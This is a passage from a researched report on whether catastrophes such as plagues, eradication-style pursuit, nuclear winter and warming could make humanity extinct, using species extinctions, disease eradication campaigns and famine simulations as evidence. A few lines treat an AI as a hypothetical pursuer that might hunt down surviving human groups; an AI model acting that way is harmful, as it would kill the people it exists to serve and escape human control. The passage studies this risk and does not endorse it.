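This case is the closest in the record to the worry about survivors living on under a stronger power. The epidemics were self-limiting, but recovery failed because colonists wanted the same resources and could take them. The colonists also needed labour, converts and sometimes allies, which gave them reasons to keep people alive that a non-human conqueror might lack.

### A record that only survivors can read

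No epidemic has ever caused human extinction, but that alone is very weak evidence that none could, because nobody would be here to record it if one had. Imagine a thousand inhabited planets, 900 of which have lost everyone to some plague. Historians on the remaining hundred would all find that their species had survived every plague, and they might well conclude that plagues pose no threat to a species. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this kind of survivorship bias in 2010 and called it the *anthropic shadow*.

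Survivorship bias can't explain why several thousand years of written history contain no plague that killed 99% of humanity, because such a plague would still have left people to write about it. The absence is therefore evidence that such plagues are rare. But it is evidence about a world without air travel or genetic engineering, and a prehistoric plague of that size might have left no trace that anyone would recognise.

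The longer record of the genus *Homo* gives a rough upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus has lasted, that this risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that risk, a lineage would have about a 10% chance of lasting 2 million years, roughly the age of the genus. If the risk were much higher, the genus would be very unlikely to have survived this long.

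Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued that survivorship bias has little effect on this estimate. People did not need 2 million years of ancestors to wonder about extinction, so if the risk were high, most of those who wondered would belong to younger lineages than ours. This argument is persuasive to the extent that intelligence could have evolved sooner, which is hard to know. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, has cautioned that the limit does not account for how past threats would interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

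Other species offer a way round the problem, because people are here to count the ones that died out.

### Species that disease has killed

Smith and colleagues reviewed the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008 and found that infectious disease had contributed to 31 of 833, or 3.7%. Habitat loss, hunting and introduced predators did far more damage. Of the 18 bird extinctions linked to disease, 16 were in Hawaii, where introduced mosquitoes brought avian malaria and pox. Several Hawaiian species survive at high altitude, where it is too cold for the malaria parasite to spread, but a warming climate is shrinking this refuge.

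The 3.7% is probably too low, because diseases leave few traces once the host is gone and museums rarely hold samples from both before and after a pathogen arrived. More recent work links more species losses to a single fungus than the total of 31.

That fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (chytrid), attacks the skin of amphibians. It came from the Korean peninsula and spread around the world through the trade in live amphibians during the last century. McCallum and colleagues report that it has driven more than 70 species extinct and endangered about 500 others, more than any other known pathogen of vertebrates. The exact number of extinctions is uncertain because biologists presume many of these species extinct only because they haven't been seen for a long time, and some of the frogs also faced other threats.

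The chytrid fungus had reservoirs that kept the danger high as frogs grew scarce. Its spores swim, so frogs can catch it from water without meeting a sick frog. Some amphibian species carry it with little harm, and tadpoles can carry it in their mouthparts while the adults of the same species die. Even so, most of the species it attacked still exist, and some have begun to recover.

The native rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, died out much faster. Black rats came ashore from a ship in 1899. Within five years people saw the native rats, which were normally active at night, wandering about sick in daylight, and by 1908 both native species were believed extinct. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013) describes how researchers later tested museum skins for DNA from a blood parasite common in black rats. They found it in specimens of one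 native species collected after the black rats came, but not in earlier ones. All the surviving specimens of the other species predate 1899, so the parasite is only a reasonable guess for that species. Black rats also compete for food, and nobody can now test how deadly the infection was.

If the parasite caused the extinction, it did so because the black rats were a reservoir and the native rats had never been exposed to the disease and had nowhere else to go. MacPhee and Greenwood think a single outbreak could wipe out a species only under the most extreme conditions. They consider it more likely that a reservoir would cause new outbreaks year after year, until only about 50 to 500 animals were left and chance events could eliminate them.

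The Tasmanian devil, a marsupial carnivore about the size of a small dog, is a test case for a disease with no reservoir in another species. Since about 1996, devils have suffered from a contagious cancer whose cells spread through bites. McCallum and Jones (2006), in *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, reported that the tumours killed nearly every infected animal within months and that some local populations had shrunk by up to 80%. They knew of no case in which a pathogen confined to one host species had driven that host to extinction. But they were not confident that the devils would be safe, because devils bite most when they mate and keep seeking mates however few are left. Transmission would therefore be frequency-dependent, meaning that it would depend on the proportion of devils infected rather than on how densely they live.

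Twenty years later, the devils still live in the wild. Their population fell from an estimated 53,000 in the mid-1990s to about 17,000 in 2020, but researchers know of no local population that the disease has eliminated. Devils began to breed younger after the disease arrived, and genetic studies found rapid change in regions of the genome linked to resistance. A few animals have recovered from their tumours.

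Researchers disagree about how safe this leaves the devils. In 2020 Austin Patton and colleagues concluded from tumour genomes that each infected devil was by then infecting only about one other, so the disease and its host might come to coexist. In 2024 Maximilian Stammnitz, Kevin Gori and Elizabeth Murchison reanalysed the work and argued that errors in the genetic data undermined that conclusion. A second contagious cancer, which arose independently, has also been spreading in the south of the island since at least 2014. The devils' survival is good evidence that a nearly always fatal disease need not wipe out its host quickly, but thirty years is too short to show that it never will.

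Some mass deaths end because the conditions that caused them pass. A bacterium that saiga antelopes normally carry without harm has killed up to 60% of the species at once during unusually warm and humid weather. Saigas often bear twins, and within a decade of the 2015 die-off their numbers had rebounded to well over a million.

Disease can also kill the last members of a species that something else has nearly wiped out. An introduced predatory snail ate the wild population of *Partula turgida*, a snail from French Polynesia, and an infection later killed the last survivors, which were captive in London Zoo. A first catastrophe that left only a few people alive could leave humanity similarly vulnerable.

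### Hunting the last case

Unlike the causes of death in all these examples, an eradication campaign has organisers who know how many targets remain and care about eliminating the last few.

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. The first plan was to vaccinate so many people that the virus would run out of hosts. That worked in some countries, but in crowded parts of India the virus kept spreading among people whom vaccinators had missed. The campaign then began searching for cases. When workers found one, they isolated the patient, traced everyone the patient had met and vaccinated the people around them, so that the virus could not spread further.

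As smallpox cases became rare, health workers expanded their searches. In India, more than 100,000 of them at a time visited some 100 million homes, and the reward for reporting a case rose from 50 rupees to 1,000 as cases disappeared. In October 1977, Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, became the last person to catch smallpox naturally. Health workers traced his contacts and vaccinated more than 50,000 people within two weeks. Searches continued for another two years to make sure that no cases remained.

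For the virus, the eradication campaign was a non-self-limiting catastrophe. If a campaign can deal with a fixed number of cases a week, its chance of dealing with any given case that week doubles each time the number of cases halves. In an epidemic that burns out, the danger to each person still susceptible falls as fewer such people remain.

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal reservoir, nearly every infected person developed a distinctive rash, and survivors were immune for life. Even so, the virus is not extinct, because two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, deliberately keep stocks of it.

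Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and buffalo, is the only infectious disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. A first African campaign, from 1962 to 1976, vaccinated huge numbers of cattle and confined the virus to a few areas. Governments then relaxed their efforts, and in the early 1980s the disease spread across much of the continent again. The later campaign had a vaccine that survived for weeks without refrigeration, so herding communities could carry it into places where vets could not easily work. People searching for remaining cases also asked herders, who knew the signs well, where they had last seen the disease.

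Near the end of the rinderpest campaign, officials deliberately stopped vaccinating cattle. Vaccinated and infected cattle carry the same antibodies, so a blood test could reveal a hidden infection only in an unvaccinated herd. The last known outbreak was among wild buffalo in Kenya in 2001, and the international bodies in charge declared the virus eradicated in 2011. Wild animals had caught rinderpest from cattle but could not sustain it for long on their own. If buffalo had been able to sustain it indefinitely, the campaign would probably have failed.

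### Covering the whole island

Clearing rats from an island takes a different method, because rats avoid people and nobody can trace their contacts. On South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic, rats from sealing and whaling ships had been eating seabird eggs and chicks for about two centuries. Between 2011 and 2015, the South Georgia Heritage Trust, a charity based in Scotland, used helicopters to scatter about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait over every part of the island where a rat might live, so that each rat would come across the bait without anyone having to find the rats.

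Glaciers made the job possible by dividing the rats into separate populations, so the team could clear one area without rats from the next moving back in. The glaciers were retreating, and a few decades later these barriers might have been gone. The trust declared the island free of rats in 2018, after sniffer dogs and thousands of detection devices found no sign of them.

The same approach failed on Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, in 2011. Bait killed about 99.9% of the rats, leaving about 60 to 80 out of perhaps 50,000 to 100,000. Within a few years the rats were as numerous as before. Nobody is sure why these few survived, but some may have eaten ripe fruit instead of the bait.

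Repeating the same bait drop might not have killed the survivors, because the targets that escape a first sweep tend to live in odd places or behave unusually. A second sweep of the same kind is likely to miss many of them again. A campaign has to learn why it missed them and change its method, as the smallpox campaign did in India.

### Where the campaigns stalled

In 1955 WHO set out to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign freed many countries of the disease but never extended to most of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, cases fell from more than a million a year in the 1940s to fewer than 20 in 1963. With so few left, the authorities stopped spraying and cut back their searches for cases. By the end of the decade, an epidemic had caused more than half a million cases on the island.

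WHO gave up the goal of eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969. By then mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT and parasites to the main drug, and donors were tired of paying. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although Sri Lanka, with better methods and more patience, has been free of it since 2016.

The campaign against polio has come much closer to eradication. When the campaign began in 1988, polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, and the original deadline for eradicating it was 2000. Two of the three wild types of the virus are gone. The third still circulates in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and it paralysed six people worldwide in 2021 and 99 in 2024.

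Most people who catch polio never know it. The virus paralyses only about one infected person in 200, so even the six cases of 2021 imply roughly 1,200 infections, nearly all of them undetected. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which sometimes regains its strength where few children have been vaccinated, and the campaign must then eradicate that strain too.

People have also obstructed vaccination. Armed groups have barred vaccinators from some districts and killed dozens of them, and distrust deepened after it emerged that the CIA had used a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. The virus benefited from this opposition without planning it.

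The eradication of smallpox and of South Georgia's rodents shows that a persistent agent can eliminate even the last survivors. The campaigns against malaria and polio suggest that it may fail if the targets are hard to see, if they adapt, or if the agent loses interest when few are left. Whether an AI would lose interest depends on its motives, which we can't infer from these campaigns.

Microbes and rats are also imperfect stand-ins for people. The rats on South Georgia didn't know that anyone was trying to kill them, but at least some people would work it out. They could store food, move, keep quiet, warn one another and attack whatever was hunting them. On the other hand, people are large, give off heat, need food every day and usually live near others. They also breed slowly, so an agent hunting them could leave long gaps between sweeps. A band of 80 survivors growing by 2% a year would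 take about 350 years to reach 80,000, while Henderson's rats made a comparable recovery almost at once.

### When hunters stop

Most hunters have never wanted to exterminate anything. They want meat, oil, skins or money, and they usually stop when the animals become too scarce to be worth the trouble. Suppose that a day's hunting costs c, that each animal sells for a price p, and that the number caught in a day is qN, where N is the number left and q measures how easy they are to catch. Hunting pays only while pqN is greater than c, so it stops when

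N = c/(pq)

If enough animals remain to breed, the species survives. Hunting of this kind is self-limiting even when the hunters have no mercy and could still reach more animals.

The protection fails if rarity raises the price. If p doubles whenever N halves, a day's hunting earns the same however few animals remain, so hunting never stops being profitable. Franck Courchamp and colleagues described this effect in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (2006). The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, is the classic example. Sailors had killed it in huge numbers for food and feathers, and as it grew scarce, museums and collectors began to pay well for skins and eggs. In June 1844 hunters landed on Eldey, a rock off Iceland, and killed the last known breeding pair for a dealer.

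Hunters can also wipe out a rare species while making their living from a more common one. By the middle of the twentieth century, blue whales in the Antarctic were too scarce to support a whaling fleet. Fleets kept sailing because fin whales were still profitable, and they killed any blue whales they met. The Antarctic blue whale population fell from about 240,000 to a few hundred by the early 1970s. Frogs that tolerate chytrid fungus have a similar effect, because they keep the danger to rarer frogs high even as those frogs disappear. Hunting bans came just in time to save the blue whales, and their numbers have been slowly increasing since.

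## What climate and famine simulations show about sudden cooling and long warming

There are written records of many plagues, but a nuclear winter has never happened, and the largest volcanic winters came long before writing. Most of what researchers know about sudden global cooling therefore comes from simulations. Researchers add smoke to a model atmosphere and calculate the effects on weather, then on harvests, and then on people.

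### Why the cold ends

Rain quickly washes out smoke that stays low in the atmosphere. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain and little vertical mixing, so particles that reach it can stay for years. Large eruptions blast sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. When the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, the world cooled by about 1 °C. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (Noy and Uher, 2022) describes the crop failures that followed on several continents, with hunger and disease in Europe, the United States and China.

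Soot from a burning city can keep rising after the fire has lifted it, because black particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them. Smoke from the forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose this way and stayed aloft for many months. Those fires show that the mechanism is real, but the smallest nuclear war that researchers usually simulate would put up at least 250 times as much soot as they did.

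The particles eventually sink low enough for rain to remove them, but the cold can outlast them. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, warns that temperatures could stay low for decades after the smoke clears, because oceans warm slowly and extra snow and ice reflect sunlight. It also mentions a possible shift to long-lasting ice-age conditions. The committee ran no simulations of its own and gave no probability for this shift. It is well established that the smoke would clear, but how quickly the harm would fade is much less certain.

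### From soot to hunger

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues published the most complete estimate of famine after a nuclear war. They simulated six wars, each lasting a week in May and putting between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and bombs also fall on China.

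Xia and colleagues took the sunlight, temperature and rainfall for each part of the world from a climate model. They used a crop model to estimate the resulting harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea. They applied the average loss for the four crops to all other crops, and based meat and milk production on the supply of pasture and feed. They assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat all stored food in the first year.

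The famine figures below are for a case where people eat half the grain that would have fed livestock, and the other half keeps some animals alive. Each is the number of people without food at the end of the second year, out of 6.7 billion in the countries studied.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | People without food | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
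| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The famine estimates ignore the direct deaths, so adding the two columns would count some people twice. In the smallest war, farmland cools by up to 1.5 °C and crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest it cools by up to 14.8 °C, and by the third and fourth years about 90% of the calories from crops are gone. (In the last ice age the global average was about 5 °C below today's.)

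Losing 80% of the population corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.6, a tenth of the hazard that would leave fewer than 1,000 people alive. But the death count stops after the second year, before harvests reach their lowest point after the largest war.

In the simulation of the largest war, most countries could feed fewer than a quarter of their people. Australia is the main exception. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories, and its wheat grows about as well as before, or better, in the cooler weather. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Xia and colleagues expect that both would receive refugees.

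With 47 million tonnes of soot, the differences are wider. If people ate half the feed grain, France would have 11% more food than in 2010. India would have 18% less, the United States 79% less and North Korea 99.5% less.

### Who gets the food

These estimates assume that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can support at that level, and nothing to everyone else. Without trade, this distribution keeps the most people alive. In the largest scenario, the figures imply that sharing food equally worldwide would provide only about 650 kilocalories per person a day. That is little more than half of what a body uses at rest, and nearly everyone would starve if it continued.

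In a real famine, food per person rises as people die. Hunger is therefore self-limiting, unlike the cold, as long as some food still grows somewhere and the survivors can reach it.

In the smaller wars, most famine deaths would come from countries failing to share food. With 47 million tonnes of soot or less, there would be enough for everyone if countries shared food evenly, households wasted none, and people ate all the grain now fed to animals. In the largest war, eating the food that households now throw away would save about 260 million people, but more than 5 billion would still have no food.

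### Disputes about soot and adaptation

How much soot a nuclear war would produce is the least certain part of these projections. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Xia and colleagues' results with those of Jon Reisner's team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who expect much less soot to form and spread. Reisner's team simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta. Critics replied that the area held too little fuel for a firestorm and that a dense city centre would burn differently.

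A National Academies committee found that researchers know little about how much there is to burn in modern cities, how much soot the fires would produce, or how much of it rain would remove as it rose. The committee also thought that countries would probably use about half their arsenals, and proposed 2,000 warheads as the baseline for a large war. Halving the soot might reduce the darkness by less than half, though, because once smoke has blocked most of the sunlight, adding more makes less difference.

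Some researchers still take much worse outcomes seriously. Brian Toon, who worked on the 2022 famine study, writes in CISAC's announcement of his Stanford lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown together could approach the population of the planet. Xia and colleagues did not model social breakdown beyond the end of trade, or count the loss of fuel and fertiliser. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes how even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water and power systems far from any explosion.

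Estimates published in 2026 mostly concern small wars. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter simulation of a nuclear war on the Ukraine-Russia border. In the simulation, 5 million tonnes of soot cools the northern hemisphere by an average of about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5 °C. The disruption lasts about six years. The researchers tested where the smoke would go, but took the amount of soot from earlier studies.

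The Exeter study also tracked radioactive material, about 40% of which eventually landed in the southern hemisphere. According to Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*, a Russian news report, the highest dose in distant countries was 0.9 millisieverts, less than people get from natural sources in a year. Fallout from a war of that size would therefore not kill people everywhere.

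Damage to the ozone layer might add to the harm. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports simulations in which a small war in the tropics harms the ozone layer as much as a larger war further north. The extra ultraviolet light would make recovery harder, and Xia and colleagues did not include it in their crop model.

Adaptation could reduce the death toll. Farmers could plant hardier crops or move them towards the equator, and factories could make sugar from wood or grow edible microbes on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from foods like these for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. It names the survival of industry, energy supplies and trade as major uncertainties. Xia and colleagues doubted that people could make all the necessary changes by the second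 year.

That doubt matters a great deal for estimates of how many billions would die, but less for whether humanity would go extinct. If only one person in a thousand had access to enough land, seed and fuel, 8 million people would survive.

### Toba and the asteroid

About 74,000 years ago Toba, also in Indonesia, erupted on a far larger scale than Tambora. Evidence has since weakened both some researchers' estimate that the eruption cooled the world by 3 to 5 °C for years and the once common belief that it reduced humanity to a few thousand people. Chad Yost and colleagues found no sign of a severe cold spell in plant remains from the bed of Lake Malawi. At Pinnacle Point in South Africa, people kept living at the same site after Toba's ash fell there. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, a review of which regions would best withstand global disasters, cite evidence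 that India and sub-Saharan Africa served as refuges.

Toba therefore supports the view that a volcanic winter leaves survivors, but it is a poor guide to how many people would survive one today. People then were few and could switch between many wild foods, whereas 8 billion people now depend mainly on a handful of crops.

An asteroid struck Mexico 66 million years ago, and about three-quarters of known species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Some simulations of the aftermath start with 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as the largest nuclear war in the table produces. In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and colleagues calculated that fine rock dust could have stayed in the atmosphere for as long as 15 years and stopped photosynthesis for almost two years. Researchers have since lowered their estimates of the sulphur released, so they are still debating what caused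 most of the extinctions.

This catastrophe was also self-limiting, because the dust settled and sunlight came back. Most species still died out because they couldn't last until the light returned. Hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, and many of the survivors were small animals that could live on seeds or dead matter.

People are large, but they can store food. If the world's stores could feed 8 billion people for four months, they could feed 1.3 billion for two years or 178 million for 15 years. But if everyone ate normally, the stores would be empty after four months, so survivors would need stocks that others could not take or a source of food that does not depend on sunlight.

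ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report disagreement over whether anyone today would survive an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. That asteroid was about ten kilometres across, and the chance of Earth being hit in the coming century by one even a kilometre across is about 1 in 120,000.

### Why warming is different

The oceans absorb much of the emitted carbon dioxide over the first few centuries, but roughly a fifth to a third is still in the air after a thousand years. Temperatures stay roughly level for centuries after emissions stop.

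Greenhouse warming is therefore not self-limiting in the way that a nuclear winter is. Like a disease with a permanent reservoir, it keeps adding to the death rate with no foreseeable end.

One reason to expect survivors is that warming takes decades, so people can move, build and change their crops, whereas soot would ruin the first harvest within months. Another is that parts of the world would remain habitable. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that 7 °C of warming would make some places so hot and humid at times that a resting person in the shade would overheat and die. At 11 or 12 °C, this would be true of the places where most people now live. Later experiments suggest that the body's limit is lower than they assumed, so these dangers would arise with less warming.

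Burning 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, roughly the amount in all known fossil fuels, would warm the world by 6.4 to 9.5 °C, according to a 2016 study by Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues. Much of the tropics might then be deadly in the hottest weather, but high mountains and land near the poles would not be. For comparison, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100.

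Emissions would also fall if industry collapsed. This would limit the danger only slowly, because it would stop the danger from growing without reducing it. Temperatures might even rise at first, since the haze from factories and power plants, which now offsets perhaps half a degree of warming, would clear within weeks. The limit would fail if someone deliberately kept releasing stronger greenhouse gases.

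### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues objected that researchers had hardly examined the worst cases. They found few studies of warming above 3 °C relative to its likelihood. They called for research into how hunger, extreme weather, disease and war might set one another off, though they did not claim that extinction was probable.

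About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. That number could reach 2 billion by 2070 if emissions and population both grew quickly. These places would then include parts of two nuclear-armed countries and laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs. A hotter world might therefore be more likely to suffer a nuclear war or a pandemic, and less able to recover from either.

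Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Hannah Ritchie replied that climate research already relied heavily on scenarios with very high emissions, even though changes in energy use had made those scenarios implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were still neglected. Moderate emissions can cause high warming if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, or if thawing ground releases a lot of methane.

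Both sides have a point, because studying high emissions is different from studying how societies fail. The cascades are plausible but still mostly speculative as evidence about extinction, and nobody has simulated one from start to finish. Warming adds to the risk mainly by making other disasters more likely, and extinction would still require something that killed the last survivors.

### Could warming run away?

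A *runaway greenhouse* would make the whole planet uninhabitable. A hotter planet normally radiates more heat to space, which eventually stops the warming. But hotter air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat. In a very hot, humid atmosphere, the heat escaping to space reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that limit, it keeps heating until its oceans have evaporated.

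In 2013 Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated that a moist atmosphere can radiate at most about 282 watts per square metre to space. The Earth now absorbs about 240 from the sun. They found that a much hotter and more humid Earth might absorb enough to exceed the limit, but that burning fossil fuels probably could not cause this. The same year, Jérémy Leconte and colleagues used a three-dimensional model that included dry regions, where heat escapes more easily. In their model, a runaway greenhouse needed about 10% more sunlight than the Earth gets today, and the sun will take about a billion years to brighten that much. When Guillaume Chaverot and colleagues simulated the transition in 2023, they also used extra sunlight to start it.

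Abrupt warming short of a runaway is harder to dismiss. In one model, the low clouds that shade much of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, and the world warms by a further 8 °C. In 2016 Max Popp and colleagues simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean. Its average temperature jumped above 55 °C at about 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, though they cautioned that Earth's threshold could be very different.

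The geological record provides some evidence against runaway warming. Emily Judd and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the Earth's average temperature has ranged from 11 to 36 °C over the past 485 million years, compared with about 15 °C now. Life survived throughout, although people could only be here to study the record if it had. An average of 36 °C would still be disastrous for people, even if some could live near the poles.

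### Places that are safe from one hazard and exposed to another

A refuge from one hazard may not be safe from another. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroids, pandemics, cyberattacks, solar storms and electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and found nowhere that was resilient to all these hazards. They recorded which countries the documents named as resilient or vulnerable, and added their own inferences from each country's features.

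| Place | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Produces surplus food, far from most likely wars, able to close its borders | Alliance with the United States, imported fuel and medicine, heat, drought and fires |
| New Zealand | Produces surplus food, surrounded by ocean that moderates the cold, able to close its borders | Volcanoes, tsunamis, solar storms, little industry |
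| Iceland | Remote, able to grow enough food, used to eruptions | So far north that it would cool sharply, very dependent on trade |
| Switzerland | Hydropower, good health care, partly protected infrastructure | Small, dependent on trade, near likely targets in Europe |

Some of these weaknesses follow from the strengths. An island can keep a disease out, but if power grids collapse, it is far from help and spare parts. A country with a lot of industry can make unusual foods in a nuclear winter, but it relies more on the electronics that a cyberattack could disable. Wind and solar power, which need no imported fuel, produce less under a darkened sky.

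Australia came up most often as resilient, and Jehn and colleagues regard it as probably the best placed country. They acknowledge that this ranking rests on limited evidence. A small group of researchers wrote many of the papers about Australia and New Zealand, and unstudied places such as Uruguay might do just as well. The hazards also did not include climate change, and Australia is one of the rich countries most vulnerable to it.

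The review measures how well a society would keep working, a much higher standard than whether anyone would survive. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow more food than they need but make few industrial goods, so they could not maintain an industrial society without trade. Some of their people could probably still continue a traditional way of life. Such places make extinction from a single hazard very unlikely. A series of different hazards is more dangerous, because the refuge from the first may be exposed to the next. People on a remote island might escape a pandemic but lack the fuel and seed to survive a volcanic winter a year later.

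## Whether the survivors could rebuild

People who survive a disaster still have to feed themselves, and so do their descendants. Rodriguez's 2020 essay is one of the few detailed attempts to work out whether they could. She imagined three catastrophes and asked how likely the collapse of civilisation would be to kill everyone within about a generation in each. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government failing together for more than six months.

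The essay gives her answers in phrases such as "very unlikely". *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) quotes the ranges these phrases stand for.

| Kill fraction | Other damage | People left at first | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None, as after a pandemic | 4 billion | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | 800 million | 1–10% |
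| 99.99% | The same, plus biological weapons | 800,000 | 10–30% |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the climate and the infrastructure are intact.

These figures are one person's judgements. She spent between one and ten hours on most of the component questions, and she calls the essay a first step. The essay covers only extinction that follows fairly directly from the collapse, not a second catastrophe, permanent technological stagnation or a lasting dystopia. A low figure in the last column therefore does not mean that humanity's long-term prospects would be good.

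### What they could live on

Survivors would begin with whatever the dead had left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. Rodriguez calls this time the *grace period*, a term from Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) is a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch.

Her estimates of its length vary. In the essay, the supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year. A year after the essay, she told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that food for 4 billion people would last only a week or two. The essay's estimate looks more accurate, because the world stores more than 800 million tonnes of grain. That would give 4 billion people 2,100 kilocalories a day for about 11 months if it could reach them all, though roughly half of it is in China.

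Rodriguez doubts that a 50% die-off would make civilisation collapse everywhere, but if it did, she expects hunger and fighting to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. One commenter on the essay found this far too gloomy, arguing that each survivor would have twice as much stored food and that they could work the better half of the farmland and the oil wells. Another replied that workers might stay at home if they expected half the population to die. The death tolls implied by these views differ by billions, but all of these outcomes are far from extinction.

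For 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so supplies would spoil before they ran out. Rodriguez expects the survivors to have at least a decade to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and means to carry on after a 50% die-off. Survivors without survival skills might find them hard to learn. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died after becoming stranded in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations. Rodriguez checked a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that stranded explorers had lacked and found nearly all of it, but she did not test whether a hungry beginner could use it.

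Survivors of a nuclear war would also face radiation. One estimate, scaled down from a 1983 study of a war with four times the explosive power of today's arsenals, is that fallout might make as much as 7.5% of the northern hemisphere's land lethal. A great many people live on that much land, but the fallout would leave most of the world habitable.

Rodriguez expects violence to subside once there is enough food for those who remain. Commenters objected that people also fight for revenge, or attack first because they fear an attack. Both motives could outlast the shortage. People without working transport would still find it hard to kill everyone on other continents.

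### When the groups fail together

After a disaster that killed 99.99% of people, the survivors would probably live in scattered groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. If each of n groups independently has a chance p of dying out, the chance that all die out is p^n. For 80 groups that each have a 90% chance of dying out, that is 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. For 800 groups at 99% each, it is about 0.03%.

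| Groups | People in each | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 80% | 17% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 99% | 92% |

The top two rows are close because about eight groups would survive on average in both. Even if 90% or 99% of groups are expected to fail, it is extremely unlikely that all of them would.

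Rodriguez's own estimate for this catastrophe is 10 to 30%, hundreds of times higher than the figures in those rows. She warns that the calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, and even a modest link makes the error large. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some condition that no group could survive. Each group's overall chance of dying out can still be 90%, but the chance that all 80 die out rises from 0.02% to just over 5%.

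The chance of extinction therefore depends heavily on what the 90% risk represents. If it reflects local misfortunes, such as a poisoned well, a bad leader or a flood, having many groups is excellent protection. But it might instead reflect doubt about whether anyone could grow food after the disaster. In the extreme case, there is an even chance that conditions are hopeless everywhere and an even chance that they are merely bad, with each group facing an 80% risk. The average risk per group is still 90%, but the chance of extinction is about 50%, and adding more groups would hardly lower it.

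Lasting cold is a shared cause of this kind, although it would be milder in some regions than in others. A pathogen that persisted in soil or wildlife could reach one group after another, even if the groups didn't travel. A pursuer would link the groups' fates even more closely, because it could use what it learned from finding one group to find the next, and it would keep looking for those that had survived by luck. The commenter who thought Rodriguez too gloomy about food made an exception for future wars. He expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from much larger arsenals than today's, with millions of nuclear weapons, many engineered diseases and billions of drones that hunt survivors, including those in bunkers.

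### How few people are enough

Isolated groups are less likely to fail together, but isolation can leave each one too small to last. In biology, the *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a good chance of persisting for a given time. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, and Wiblin and Harris put the number at around 300 in their summary.

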